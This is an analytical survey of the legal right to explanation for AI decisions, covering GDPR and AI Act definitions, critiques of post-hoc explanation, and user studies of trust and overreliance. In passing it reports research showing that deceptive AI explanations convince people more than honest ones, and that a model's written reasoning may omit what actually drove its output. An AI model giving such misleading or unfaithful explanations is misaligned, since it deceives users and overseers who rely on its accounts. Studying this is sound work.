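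Wasserman Rozen and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri's definition of an explanation as "an act of spotting the main reasons or factors" that led to a decision. A justification, by contrast, shows why the decision was right. A company that dismisses staff and says it no longer needs them has explained the dismissals. If it adds that a recession has cut demand for its services, it has started to justify them. But Wasserman Rozen and colleagues then treat the two together as reason-giving, so a lawyer who asks for an explanation may well expect some justification with it.

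Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act defines "explanation". The GDPR refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved", while Article 86 of the AI Act grants a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken". A system's role depends partly on the bank's practices, such as whether a loan officer may overrule the score and how often officers do so, which no explanation method can compute from the model. The Act's notion of transparency is wider. As Hummel and colleagues read it, it covers technical documentation, information about what the system can do, and whatever deployers need to interpret its output and use it properly. A system could be transparent to the bank in this sense without the applicant learning anything.

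Standards bodies also disagree about the vocabulary. In NIST's risk framework, transparency can answer what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the output means to the user. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, instead assigns the question "why" to explainability, which it defines as the property of expressing the important factors behind a result in a way people can understand. A note adds that the answer does not attempt to argue that the system's action was the best one, so the definition excludes what lawyers call justification.

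| | Machine learning | AI Act | Technical standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An understandable account of how inputs led to an output | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | How the system reached a decision (NIST), or the important factors behind a result (ISO) |
| Transparency | Often a synonym for interpretability | Documentation and information, mainly for deployers | What happened in the system (NIST), or the availability of suitable information about it (ISO) |
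| Interpretability | Usually, a model simple enough to follow directly | Something deployers must be able to do with an output | Why the system reached a decision, and what the output means to the user (NIST) |

These differences can cause practical trouble. A lawyer who has read NIST's framework might write "interpretable" into a contract with a software supplier, wanting a model the bank's staff can follow. The supplier could deliver a black box with a guide to what each score means and argue that it met the contract. An engineer can make the opposite mistake and read "the logic involved" as a request for the model's formula. The Court of Justice has held that providing the formula is not enough.

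Sovrano and colleagues count at least five definitions of explanation, each from a different strand of philosophy. They choose the one they consider closest to legal usage, which defines explanations as "answers to implicit or explicit questions" that help someone understand. Such a legal explanation may address the average customer, regardless of what a particular applicant knows, and may cover more than causes. This definition makes the disagreement between the lawyer and the engineer easy to state. SHAP answers a question about how to divide up the difference between two scores, but an applicant may want to know why the bank is allowed to hold a change of address against her.

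### The argument of *Lost in Translation*

For Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, better definitions would not solve the problem, because they think the right to an explanation presupposes a human decision-maker. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The right to an explanation takes its purposes from reason-giving, which serves to improve decisions, respect the autonomy of the people affected, support due process and strengthen the authority of the decision-making system.
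2. Reason-giving works mainly by influencing a human decision-maker.
3. A post-hoc explanation has no influence on the model it explains.
4. Such explanations therefore do nothing to improve decisions, do little or nothing for autonomy, and give due process only weak support.
5. They can still strengthen the system's authority, because explanations make people more willing to trust it.
6. Authority without the other benefits is dangerous, because people may trust decisions that do not deserve it.

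*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023), a shorter version of the argument, distinguishes giving reasons as part of making a decision from giving reasons for a finished one. Expecting to give reasons may make a loan officer more careful, but nothing similar happens with the bank's model. It calculates the score, and then a separate program calculates the explanation. If the bank switched that program off, every applicant would get the same score.

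On autonomy, they doubt that a machine's output can show respect, because a machine does not acknowledge anybody. On due process, they think the methods give only a clue to why the model produced its output, and an expert must then investigate further. An applicant without technical training could understand little of a SHAP chart unless somebody explained it to her. They cite earlier research that found local explanation methods mostly served engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before deployment.

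Their evidence about authority comes partly from trends in XAI research, as described in a review by Ingrid Nunes and Dietmar Jannach of several decades of papers on explanations. Research that aimed to show how systems work had levelled off or declined, while research on making users more trusting, more satisfied or more willing to buy had grown. But the figures end in 2017, and the review covered both systems that recommend products and systems that support decisions. Research on product recommendations would naturally include persuasion, and does not show what a bank's explanations do.

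Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider explanation methods valuable to engineers, but they want regulators to rely on them less and to examine the system itself, including its data and how its makers developed it. In their shorter paper, they suggest that a right to an explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had raised a similar concern in 2017, warning of a "transparency fallacy" in which people receive a remedy of little practical use.

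### Which purposes the right has to serve

The right to an explanation clearly draws on the practice of reason-giving, but it need not serve all the same purposes. The Court of Justice derived the European right from people's need to express a view on a decision and contest it, which is a due process purpose. A doctor's duty to explain an operation exists so that the patient can make a choice, and nobody considers it defective for failing to restrain the doctor. If the European right only has to help people challenge decisions, an explanation of a bank's decision can satisfy it without improving the bank's judgement.

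Wasserman Rozen and colleagues could reply that supporters of the right have promised much more. They cite scholars who expected explanations to reveal bias, promote fairness and make AI accountable. This is a good reply to those scholars, but the argument against the right itself would still rest on due process, where Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations have limited value. The first step of their argument is therefore a more accurate account of what people hoped the right would do than of the law.

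Their second step, that reasons matter mainly for their effect on the person who gives them, is also too strong. They infer it largely from juries, and the inference fits some other unreasoned decisions badly. Reasons also help the people who review a decision, even when the duty to give them makes no one more careful. When the Supreme Court rejected the Secretary of Commerce's explanation for the census question, that duty had plainly not made him candid, but it had given the judges a stated reason to compare with 12,000 pages of documents.

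If a bank says it rejected an applicant because she had been in her job for only eight months, a judge can compare that reason with the bank's other decisions. A judge can use a Shapley value of −0.35 for her job to identify which fact to verify, but cannot derive from it a rule to apply to anyone else, because two models can give her the same value and treat other applicants differently. This problem lies in the content of the explanation, so it would remain even if software could feel pressure.

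### Whom the duty puts under pressure

The law imposes the duty to explain on the deployer, or in some cases on a company such as a credit agency, not on the model. The people who run these organisations choose the inputs, the threshold and the model, and they know that they may have to explain the results. The American law relied on this pressure from the start. The duty can even rule out a model before it has scored anyone, as in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance against models too complex for lenders to explain.

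Explanations can also help people correct a model, such as the classifier that relied on the word "Posting". In the loan example, a manager who reads a few hundred refusal letters might notice how often they mention a change of address, ask why, and find that the model treats students who move every summer as bad risks. The third step of the argument, that an explanation has no influence on the model, is true of the score already calculated, but people can use explanations to improve later decisions by changing the next version of the model.

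Wasserman Rozen and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that explaining predictions might influence developers, auditors and deployers, but say someone should first show that the effect exists. That is reasonable, and there is little evidence either way. In the Bank of England's survey, far more firms used an explanation method than claimed to understand their AI completely, which is at least a reason for caution.

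They could also reply that the pressure falls in the wrong place. A loan officer who must explain a refusal has to think about that applicant, whereas a manager who approves a model looks mostly at averages, so somebody with an unusual history may be refused without anyone having considered their case. The pressure may also lead a bank to look for a method that produces less awkward explanations instead of improving its model, as Bordt and colleagues warned.

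Language models complicate the claim that explanations do not influence the decisions they explain. When a model writes out its reasoning before making a recommendation, that reasoning can affect the recommendation, because the model continues from the text it has already written. This still differs from the officer's case, because the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model most.

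### Reasons without motives

An automated decision can come with a legal reason even though no mind with motives made it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues count even the description of an offence on a traffic ticket as a simple form of reason-giving. If a speed camera issues the ticket automatically, the camera has no motive and does not worry about an appeal, yet the driver gets an adequate legal reason: the limit was 50 kilometres an hour, her car was travelling at 63, and the law makes that an offence. She can dispute the measurement or argue that a different limit applied. The reason is adequate because a legislature adopted the rule in advance and a public authority answers for applying it.

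The law expects reasons from organisations, even though they too have no single mind. Three board members might vote to close a branch from different motives, but the company can adopt one official ground and defend it. A bank that uses a short scorecard can do the same. If it has decided that applicants lose points for having been in a job for less than a year, software can apply the rule and print the reason, and the bank can defend both.

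The boosted-tree model therefore lacks a rule that somebody adopted before the decision. The bank could try to supply one afterwards by looking at the attributions and announcing that it regards a recent change of address as a sign of risk. That would be too late under the *Chenery* standard, which American courts apply to agencies, because nobody at the bank relied on that ground when it refused the applicant. *Chenery* does not bind private lenders, but the same objection applies to treating the announcement as the bank's reason.

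The bank would be in a better position if its staff had considered the inputs when they approved the model and had recorded why each was acceptable. An explanation method would then identify which of the approved inputs mattered for the applicant, and the record would contain the bank's reasons for using them. This is probably the best answer to *Lost in Translation*, but it assumes that staff can judge inputs one at a time, whereas a boosted-tree model often uses them in combination. The staff may have approved job tenure and address separately without considering how the model treats people who have just changed both. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite, recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, which avoids this difficulty because people can read such a model's rules before they adopt it.

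The objection about autonomy is harder to answer. The bank's staff can treat the applicant as someone capable of arguing back, but if software made the decision, wrote the refusal letter and sent it, no one at the bank has addressed her. She might reasonably feel that nobody had respected her, even if the letter was accurate and gave a ground the bank had adopted in advance. However, a driver who gets an automatic speeding ticket is in the same position, and few people consider that a serious insult. How much this matters probably depends on what is at stake and on whether the decision requires judgement about the person.

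### Whether machines face a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people explain their decisions little better than AI does, and that some proposals for regulating algorithms risk setting an unrealistically high standard. A judge need only state what she believed and was trying to achieve, not describe what her neurons were doing, and they think the law should seek explanations of algorithms at a similar level. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment on judges lends their objection some support.

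The objection weakens the complaint that explanation methods are only approximate, because people's accounts of their own decisions are often approximate too. But it does not answer the main argument of *Lost in Translation*, which does not assume that human reasons are accurate. Having to give reasons could restrain a judge even if she misunderstands her own motives, because she must still find a respectable argument and other people can hold her to it later. The bank's list of Shapley values does not commit the bank in this way unless the bank turns it into a rule.

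Company directors often depend on advice they could not have produced themselves. Under German company law, a director who relies on an expert must still check whether the advice is plausible. The director need not understand everything the expert knows, but can ask questions, look for contradictions and compare the advice with other information. A similar requirement for AI would not hold it to a higher standard than a human adviser. The requirement might be harder to meet, though, because directors who doubt an attribution cannot question the software about it as they could question an expert.

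There are also good reasons for treating people and machines differently. An examiner can run the bank's model ten thousand times, changing one fact at a time, which nobody can do with a loan officer. It makes sense to require this test of software, where it is easy to run, even though people could never be tested that way. A model also repeats a mistake in every similar application, whereas one officer's prejudice affects only the applications she handles. These differences may justify a stricter standard for machines, but it would be a standard for testing them, and better explanations might do little to meet it.

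### Correlations and legal grounds

Other critics start from how models learn. Engelfriet (2025) argues in *An Uninterpretable Right* that the right to an explanation in the AI Act and the GDPR is "reassuring but ultimately misleading" because legal and machine reasoning are fundamentally mismatched. Legal explanations assume that one can speak of causes, but a model trained on past loans has only found patterns that predict repayment. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues make the related point that people expect an explanation to draw on some knowledge of the world, whereas such a model contains only what its makers put in.

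Whether the mismatch exists depends on which cause one means. An engineer can establish whether the change of address caused the refusal by changing it in the file and running the model again. In this respect, an automated decision is easier to explain causally than a human one. But the model cannot show whether moving house makes people less likely to repay. Perhaps people often move because they have lost a job, and the move itself has no effect on repayment. An applicant who moved to be near her sister would then be refused because of a pattern that has nothing to do with her.

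Credit law often accepts unexplained statistical patterns. The American commentary gives the age of an applicant's car as an example, and the German statute uses a test of statistical relevance. A lender can therefore give a legally adequate reason without knowing why the pattern holds, so *An Uninterpretable Right* seems to overstate the mismatch between technical explanations and legal reasons in the case of loans.

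The argument is much stronger where the law sets conditions for a decision. Suppose a statute entitles people to a benefit if they are too ill to work, and an agency uses a model that predicts which claims will fail. The agency rejects a claimant because she resembles people whose claims failed before. Her age, postcode and previous job may all have contributed to the prediction, and an explanation method may report this accurately. But none of these facts shows that she is able to work. The explanation would be useful mainly as evidence that the agency had predicted whether her claim would fail instead of assessing whether she was too ill to work, and a more faithful method would only make that mistake clearer.

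### Matching methods to legal requirements

Some researchers have taken a more practical approach and asked which methods come closest to what particular laws require. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues did this for European and German law, covering the plausibility checks that company directors must make, the GDPR, and the rules on product safety and liability. For each, they used existing classifications of XAI methods to work out which properties an explanation would need.

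They concluded that each area of law requires different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them. The main shortcomings were in correctness (also called faithfulness) and in estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation. If they are right, a supplier cannot sensibly advertise a method as "legally compliant" without specifying which law. A chart that helps a director judge whether a forecast is plausible may be useless to someone whose loan the same company refused.

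*The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to examine how legal experts assessed XAI explanations of a credit decision with the GDPR in mind. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and saw problems with using them to exercise the applicant's rights. They disagreed about how serious this was, with views ranging from scepticism to optimism. If legal experts find such explanations hard to follow, most applicants presumably will too, although clearer presentation might reduce the difficulty.

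#### Ranking the methods

The ranking by Sovrano and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to match methods to the AI Act. They started with more than 100 methods covered in 30 surveys, narrowed the methods down to ten, and scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Three concern faithfulness: whether the explanation includes only inputs that mattered, whether it includes all of them, and whether it covers the model's full rationale. Two concern robustness: whether similar cases get similar explanations, and whether the result is easy to manipulate. The last two concern length and detail. ChatGPT proposed the first set of scores, and the researchers changed every one after consulting the literature.

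A lawyer on the team decided which properties each provision of the Act requires. A mandatory property gets a legal weight $\lambda$ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. Within each category, such as faithfulness, the method's result is a weighted average,

$$w=\frac{\sum_s\lambda_s q_s}{\sum_s\lambda_s}$$

where $q_s$ is its score on property $s$ divided by 5. The overall result is the plain average of the categories. The authors first exclude methods of the wrong type, such as those that describe only the model's average behaviour when the law asks about one decision.

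For Article 86, they treat four criteria as mandatory: both kinds of error about inputs, the stability of the explanation and its brevity. They treat resistance to manipulation as partly required. SHAP scored 5 on both kinds of error, 4 on stability, 4 on resistance to manipulation and 3 on brevity. Its category results are therefore 1, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.8. The same calculation gives the following results for SHAP and three other methods, including Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, and DiCE, which produces counterfactuals.

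| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for the Act's other explanation duties, scoring 0.84 for the information and oversight that deployers need and 0.76 for the provider's technical documentation. The rankings stayed the same when the legal weights were changed by up to 0.2 in either direction.

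That test weighted the categories equally throughout, and the result for Article 86 depends on this weighting. Without robustness, the average of faithfulness and brevity puts Anchors first with 0.85, while SHAP and DiCE tie at 0.80. Robustness has a good legal justification, since two people in the same position should not get different explanations. But DiCE scores badly on it partly because there are many ways to turn a refusal into an approval, and different runs find different ones. Several true counterfactuals may be more useful to an applicant than one stable list of attributions.

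The ranking also does not cover some of what Article 86 requires. None of the seven properties measures whether an explanation describes the system's role in the bank's procedure or states a ground that the bank would defend. According to the paper, the scores are meaningful only in comparison with the other methods ranked and are not proof of compliance. A bank could adopt the top-ranked method and still send a letter that does not meet the article's requirements.

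#### A test on a hospital system

Hummel and colleagues based their analysis on a single system for coordinators of intensive care units, who must decide which patients to move to another ward when the unit is full and somebody else needs a bed. A neural network predicts how much longer each patient will need to stay and the patient's risks of death and readmission. It does not recommend whom to move. The developers planned to add explanations to the predictions, such as a SHAP chart showing how the five most important measurements had affected the predicted stay over several hours.

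The team had five members: two from the company developing the system, two specialists in the AI Act and an outside professor. Between March 2024 and January 2025 they compared the Act's requirements with the needs of the people involved. They also ran a workshop with clinicians, interviewed some and followed one on ward rounds. They concluded that the system was probably high-risk, because it helps decide who is eligible for care, but that the developer could certify its compliance without an outside inspector, which would make the developer partly its own regulator.

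The team found that explanations could contribute to three of the Act's requirements. A chart might discourage clinicians from following a prediction uncritically, which would reduce a risk the provider has to manage. It could also help the hospital interpret the output, as the transparency rules require, and support human oversight. The team analysed what the charts could do but did not test whether clinicians who saw them made better decisions, and two of its five members had an interest in a favourable answer.

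Patients had the weakest position in the team's comparison. The Act gives most of its duties to providers and deployers, and a patient has no power to change how the system works. The team suggests that explanations could help clinicians talk to patients about decisions, but acknowledges that an explanation of a prediction "does not assess whether it is right or wrong". If a patient asks why she had to leave intensive care, the chart can show that a steady heart rate shortened her predicted stay. The clinician would still have to explain why that made it acceptable to move her, and why she had to give up a bed rather than someone else.

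## How explanations affect the people who receive them

Hummel and colleagues suggested that a chart explaining each prediction might discourage clinicians from following it uncritically. Researchers have tested similar ideas in many experiments, usually by giving people advice from an AI system, with or without an explanation, and recording how they use it. Explanations often make people trust the system more, but much less often help them tell good advice from bad.

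### Trust and warranted trust

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because a credit reference agency has confused her with someone of the same name, and the bank's model has counted a debt of €8,000 that she does not owe. The bank writes to her that her level of debt was the main reason for the refusal. The letter is clear and matches what the model did, but the decision is wrong. The letter may convince her that the bank looked carefully at her case, so that she trusts the bank more even though it made a mistake. It could also lead her to ask which debts the bank means, and so to discover the mistake.

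Trust in a system is warranted when people rely on it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines overreliance in the usual way, as accepting a system's output when it is incorrect or leaving a decision to it when that is inappropriate. To detect overreliance, researchers need to know how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. A questionnaire about how much people trust the system doesn't measure either rate. An explanation helps people judge the advice only if it widens the gap between the two rates.

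Researchers have not always separated helping users decide well from persuading them to accept a recommendation. The studies in Nunes and Jannach's review used explanations for both purposes, among others. An online shop could achieve the second by persuading a customer to buy a product she later regrets. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, notes that explanations may raise trust in some contexts but not in all.

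### Explanations with nothing in them

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people using a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person said they were in a rush, 94% agreed. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. Langer called such information "placebic". For the larger favour of twenty pages, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, while 42% agreed when they heard the real one.

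Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in 2019. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended meals, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. But with about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, and little depends on the choice of a meal. More depends on a loan, as with the twenty pages, so a refused applicant may well notice that a letter gives no real reason.

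A false explanation may do more damage than an empty one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which about 1,200 people judged with the help of an AI system whether news headlines were true. Deceptive explanations persuaded them more than honest ones did, and strengthened belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did. People were less easily misled when the explanation had no logical bearing on the verdict, so they were paying some attention to what it said.

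### Following wrong advice

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Plain-language explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not make them any better at overriding incorrect advice. Average accuracy still improved because most of the advice was correct, though that gain does not help a buyer whose car the system got wrong.

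Earlier research has mostly found similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite one meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. Another, covering 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not check the answers themselves. They recruited high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, of which four were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments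 both for and against. The reported accuracy figures imply the following rates:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 12 points |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

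Palod and colleagues conclude that the one-sided explanations were "persuasive but not informative". Their figures only partly support this. The argument for the answer led people to accept more wrong answers but many more right ones, so the gap between the two widened. False trust, which they measured as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that got no explanation. With only 25 people in each group, a five-point difference in accepting wrong answers could easily be chance. The most promising result came from giving arguments on both sides, the only format that clearly raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

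The effect of an explanation also depends on the reader's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. People with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time. Experienced people did so 36.9% of the time with text and 59.0% with bar charts, the format that misled them most. A bank that tested its explanatory letters on its own data scientists would therefore learn little about how the letters affect customers.

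*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports two user studies on predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime. No type of explanation changed any measure of whether people's trust was appropriate, compared with the other types or with no explanation. In the first study, however, people reported more trust when they got an explanation that combined several types. The paper suggests that they may have thought they understood the system better than they did.

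That feeling of understanding seems to account for much of the trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) showed 128 people charts produced by explanation methods, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The written explanation raised people's sense that they understood the system by 0.47 standard deviations of the individual changes, and their trust by 0.39. Statistically, the increase in felt understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust (0.239 of 0.255). Both measures were self-reported, so they do not establish that anyone understood the system correctly. An applicant who reads a fluent letter about her debts may feel that she understands why she was refused, even if the letter describes someone else's debts.

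### When explanations help people catch mistakes

In a study reported by Martina Mara and her co-authors in 2023, 328 visitors to an Austrian media art festival hunted for mushrooms in an artificial forest, using an app that identified them from photographs. In one part of the experiment, some visitors saw only whether the app considered a mushroom edible, while others also saw which parts of the picture had influenced it and similar mushrooms from its training data. The visitors who got these explanations judged more mushrooms correctly but did not trust the app significantly more, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

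The visitors had the mushroom in front of them, so if the app pointed to a red cap with white spots and the cap was brown, they could see that something was wrong. This seems to be an important difference from the experiments where explanations failed. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance better than whether they were given an explanation. The exam candidates could verify little, which may be why it helped them to see opposing arguments they could weigh.

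Contradictions can also help people avoid relying on wrong answers. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on the wrong ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which people questioned an AI system more when its visual and written explanations conflicted. When both explanations were wrong in the same direction, they reinforced each other. But people do not always use such warnings. Some participants in the used-car experiment could see separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. They followed the advice more when the two agreed, even though the researchers had designed the experiment so that agreement did not indicate accuracy, and they did not change their decisions when the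 two disagreed.

Another approach, "cognitive forcing", changes the procedure instead of the explanation. People must think for themselves before they can accept the advice, for example by recording a first judgement. This reduces overreliance but takes more effort, which a bank processing thousands of applications may not want to pay for.

A loan applicant knows better than anyone at the bank what she owes and when she changed jobs. If the bank has a debt wrong, a letter that gives the amount and the creditor's name lets her spot the error at once, whereas one that cites only "level of debt" might not. But she can't check how much weight the model gave the debt, or whether other applicants with the same debt got loans. Explanations can therefore help her find errors in her data more readily than flaws in the model.

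### The Dublin court study

Most of these experiments concern people who use an AI system's advice, and much less research covers the people affected by a decision. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, showed people automated loan decisions with varying amounts of explanation. The amount affected whether people thought they were adequately informed, and people who thought so also rated the system as more trustworthy. But the study did not examine whether they would accept a wrong decision.

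Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin have since studied how explanations affect people's willingness to appeal. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, they asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

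| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Trust rose substantially for such a short intervention, but from a low level. Even with an explanation, emotional confidence stayed below the midpoint of the scale, and the average participant still leaned towards appealing. The release includes no measure of how much answers varied, so these effects are hard to compare with those in other experiments.

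The researchers attribute the effect to procedural justice, meaning people's sense that the process treated them fairly. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers controlled who got an explanation but not who felt respected, and people who trust a court for other reasons may also be more inclined to say that it respects them.

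On a favourable reading, people were entitled to the explanations and reasonably became more willing to accept the result after receiving them. Someone who suspects that a machine decided her case at random has a reason to appeal, and she loses that reason once she learns otherwise. An appeal costs her money and delays other people's cases. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, lends this reading some support. In their experiments, people saw AI judges as less fair than human ones, but the difference shrank when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret and the parties got a hearing. Much of the difference appeared to come from beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge had been, so people were not responding to courtesy alone.

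On a critical reading, the explanations discouraged people from challenging rulings without helping them judge whether the rulings were right. A general account of how the AI works doesn't show whether it made a mistake in a particular case, yet it lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation itself. Courts also have their own interest in fewer appeals. *Algorithms in the court* notes that writers have long praised procedural fairness as a means of keeping litigants satisfied and cooperative, and *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, a study of Dutch criminal cases, proposes it as a possible way to reduce appeals and their costs.

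An average intention to appeal cannot settle which reading is right. Suppose a court rules against 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and 60 would appeal if they got no explanation. Two different explanations could both reduce the number of appeals to 45:

| | Appeals by the 20 wrongly decided | Appeals by the 80 rightly decided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone | 9 | 36 | 45 |
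| Explanation that helps people judge | 18 | 27 | 45 |

If every justified appeal succeeds, the second explanation leads to twice as many corrected mistakes as the first. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give some participants a ruling with a discoverable error and see whether explanations made those participants more likely to appeal. Until someone does this, a fall in appeals is poor evidence that an explanation has worked.

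Imagined cases also differ from real ones. The Dutch study notes that intending to protest against a verdict is not the same as appealing. A real litigant may have a lawyer who reads an explanation mainly for weaknesses and advises an appeal because of it. People also react strongly to losing. In an online experiment with 929 people, reported in a paper co-written by the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer, a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether people found an AI system's allocation of resources fair and accepted it. The Dublin participants all lost, so that study at least shows that explanations can matter to people who have a reason to be unhappy. Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) finds the use of AI in justice is outpacing independent evidence about its effects on the people involved.

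### Judges and loan officers

Where the law requires human review, an explanation also reaches a professional who can overrule the system and who knows more than a refused applicant. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which clinicians accepted an AI system's findings from medical images more readily than its overall synthesis, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves. But professionals also have to consider who will blame them.

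*Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* argues that a judge finds it safer to follow a risk score than to depart from it. Its example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge who detains someone with a high score can point to an apparently scientific basis for the decision, whereas a judge who releases the same person must justify the decision alone and will take the blame if the person commits another crime. Nobody can ever prove that a person the judge detained would not have reoffended.

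On this account, an explanation can make the pressure worse. If the software lists prior arrests as the main factor, the judge can repeat this in the written decision, where it sounds like a legal ground although nobody has asked whether those arrests justify detaining this defendant. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a conceptual case study of COMPAS, not from observing judges.

Judges' behaviour in practice is less clear-cut. Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail at first but drifted back towards their old habits over the following years. They are unlikely to have done so if they felt unsafe departing from the scores. The pressure to follow them probably depends on local circumstances, such as whether judges face elections and whether anyone compares their decisions with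 the scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe the research on AI in bail, sentencing and parole as fragmented, with differing assumptions and concepts, so one state's experience is not enough to draw a general conclusion.

A loan officer's incentives are similar. If she approves an applicant whom the model scored badly and the applicant defaults, her manager may ask why she ignored the score. If she refuses someone who would have repaid, the bank never finds out. An explanation that lists the applicant's debts gives her an easy reason to refuse, and she has little incentive to check whether the debts are real. The paper on COMPAS recommends interpretable models together with an effective power to disagree. That power would have little effect at a bank where officers had to write a memo only when they departed from the score. Requiring them to give reasons for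 following it too would at least make the two choices equally laborious. An officer who had to confirm the €8,000 debt before relying on it might also discover that it belonged to someone else.

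## Explanation, justification and what a person is owed

Suppose the €8,000 debt does belong to the applicant. If the bank tells her, "Your debt lowered the score," it gives an explanation, a true account of what caused the decision. If it tells her, "Lenders may refuse applicants whose debt exceeds their means to repay, and yours does," it gives a justification, an account of why the decision was right or at least permitted. People use "because" for both, so the two are easy to confuse.

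The explanation and the justification need different checks. An engineer can check the explanation by lowering the debt in the applicant's file, running the model again and seeing whether the score rises. Checking the justification does not require the model. A justification consists of a standard and the facts that bring a case under it, so someone has to ask whether lenders may use that standard and whether it applies to her, given her income and debts. If she disputes the standard itself, the bank has to defend it, perhaps by pointing out that a loan she cannot repay would harm her as well.

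A decision can have an explanation without a justification, or the reverse. Suppose a bank's model uses data from social networks, which researchers have tried in credit scoring, and rejects an applicant because several of her friends have defaulted. When engineers remove the friends' data, the model approves her. The friends' defaults explain the refusal but don't justify it, because they do not show that she cannot pay her own debts. The EU's credit directive also limits lenders to relevant information about the consumer's financial and economic circumstances.

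Now suppose another applicant takes home €1,900 a month, and her living costs, existing debts and new instalments would come to €2,100. Any sensible lender would refuse her. The bank's model did refuse her, but the bank rents it from a supplier and nobody can say which of her data mattered. The refusal has a sound justification even though its cause is unknown. The model may have based it on her debts, or only on data about her friends.

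Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, distinguishes three kinds of explanation. A causal explanation gives causes, a normative explanation gives the reasons in favour of an action, and an intentional explanation gives the reasons the person actually acted on. When a conscientious loan officer refuses an applicant because the applicant cannot afford the loan, that fact appears in all three. A model has no such intention to connect what caused a refusal with what would justify it, so someone has to arrange or check that the two match.

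### The case for demanding justification

In *Explanation < Justification*, Gillis and Simons (2019) argued that the debate over the GDPR had focused too much on explanation. Starting from accountability, they argued that a duty to answer for a decision is a duty to justify it, and that explanations are valuable only when they help an institution justify itself.

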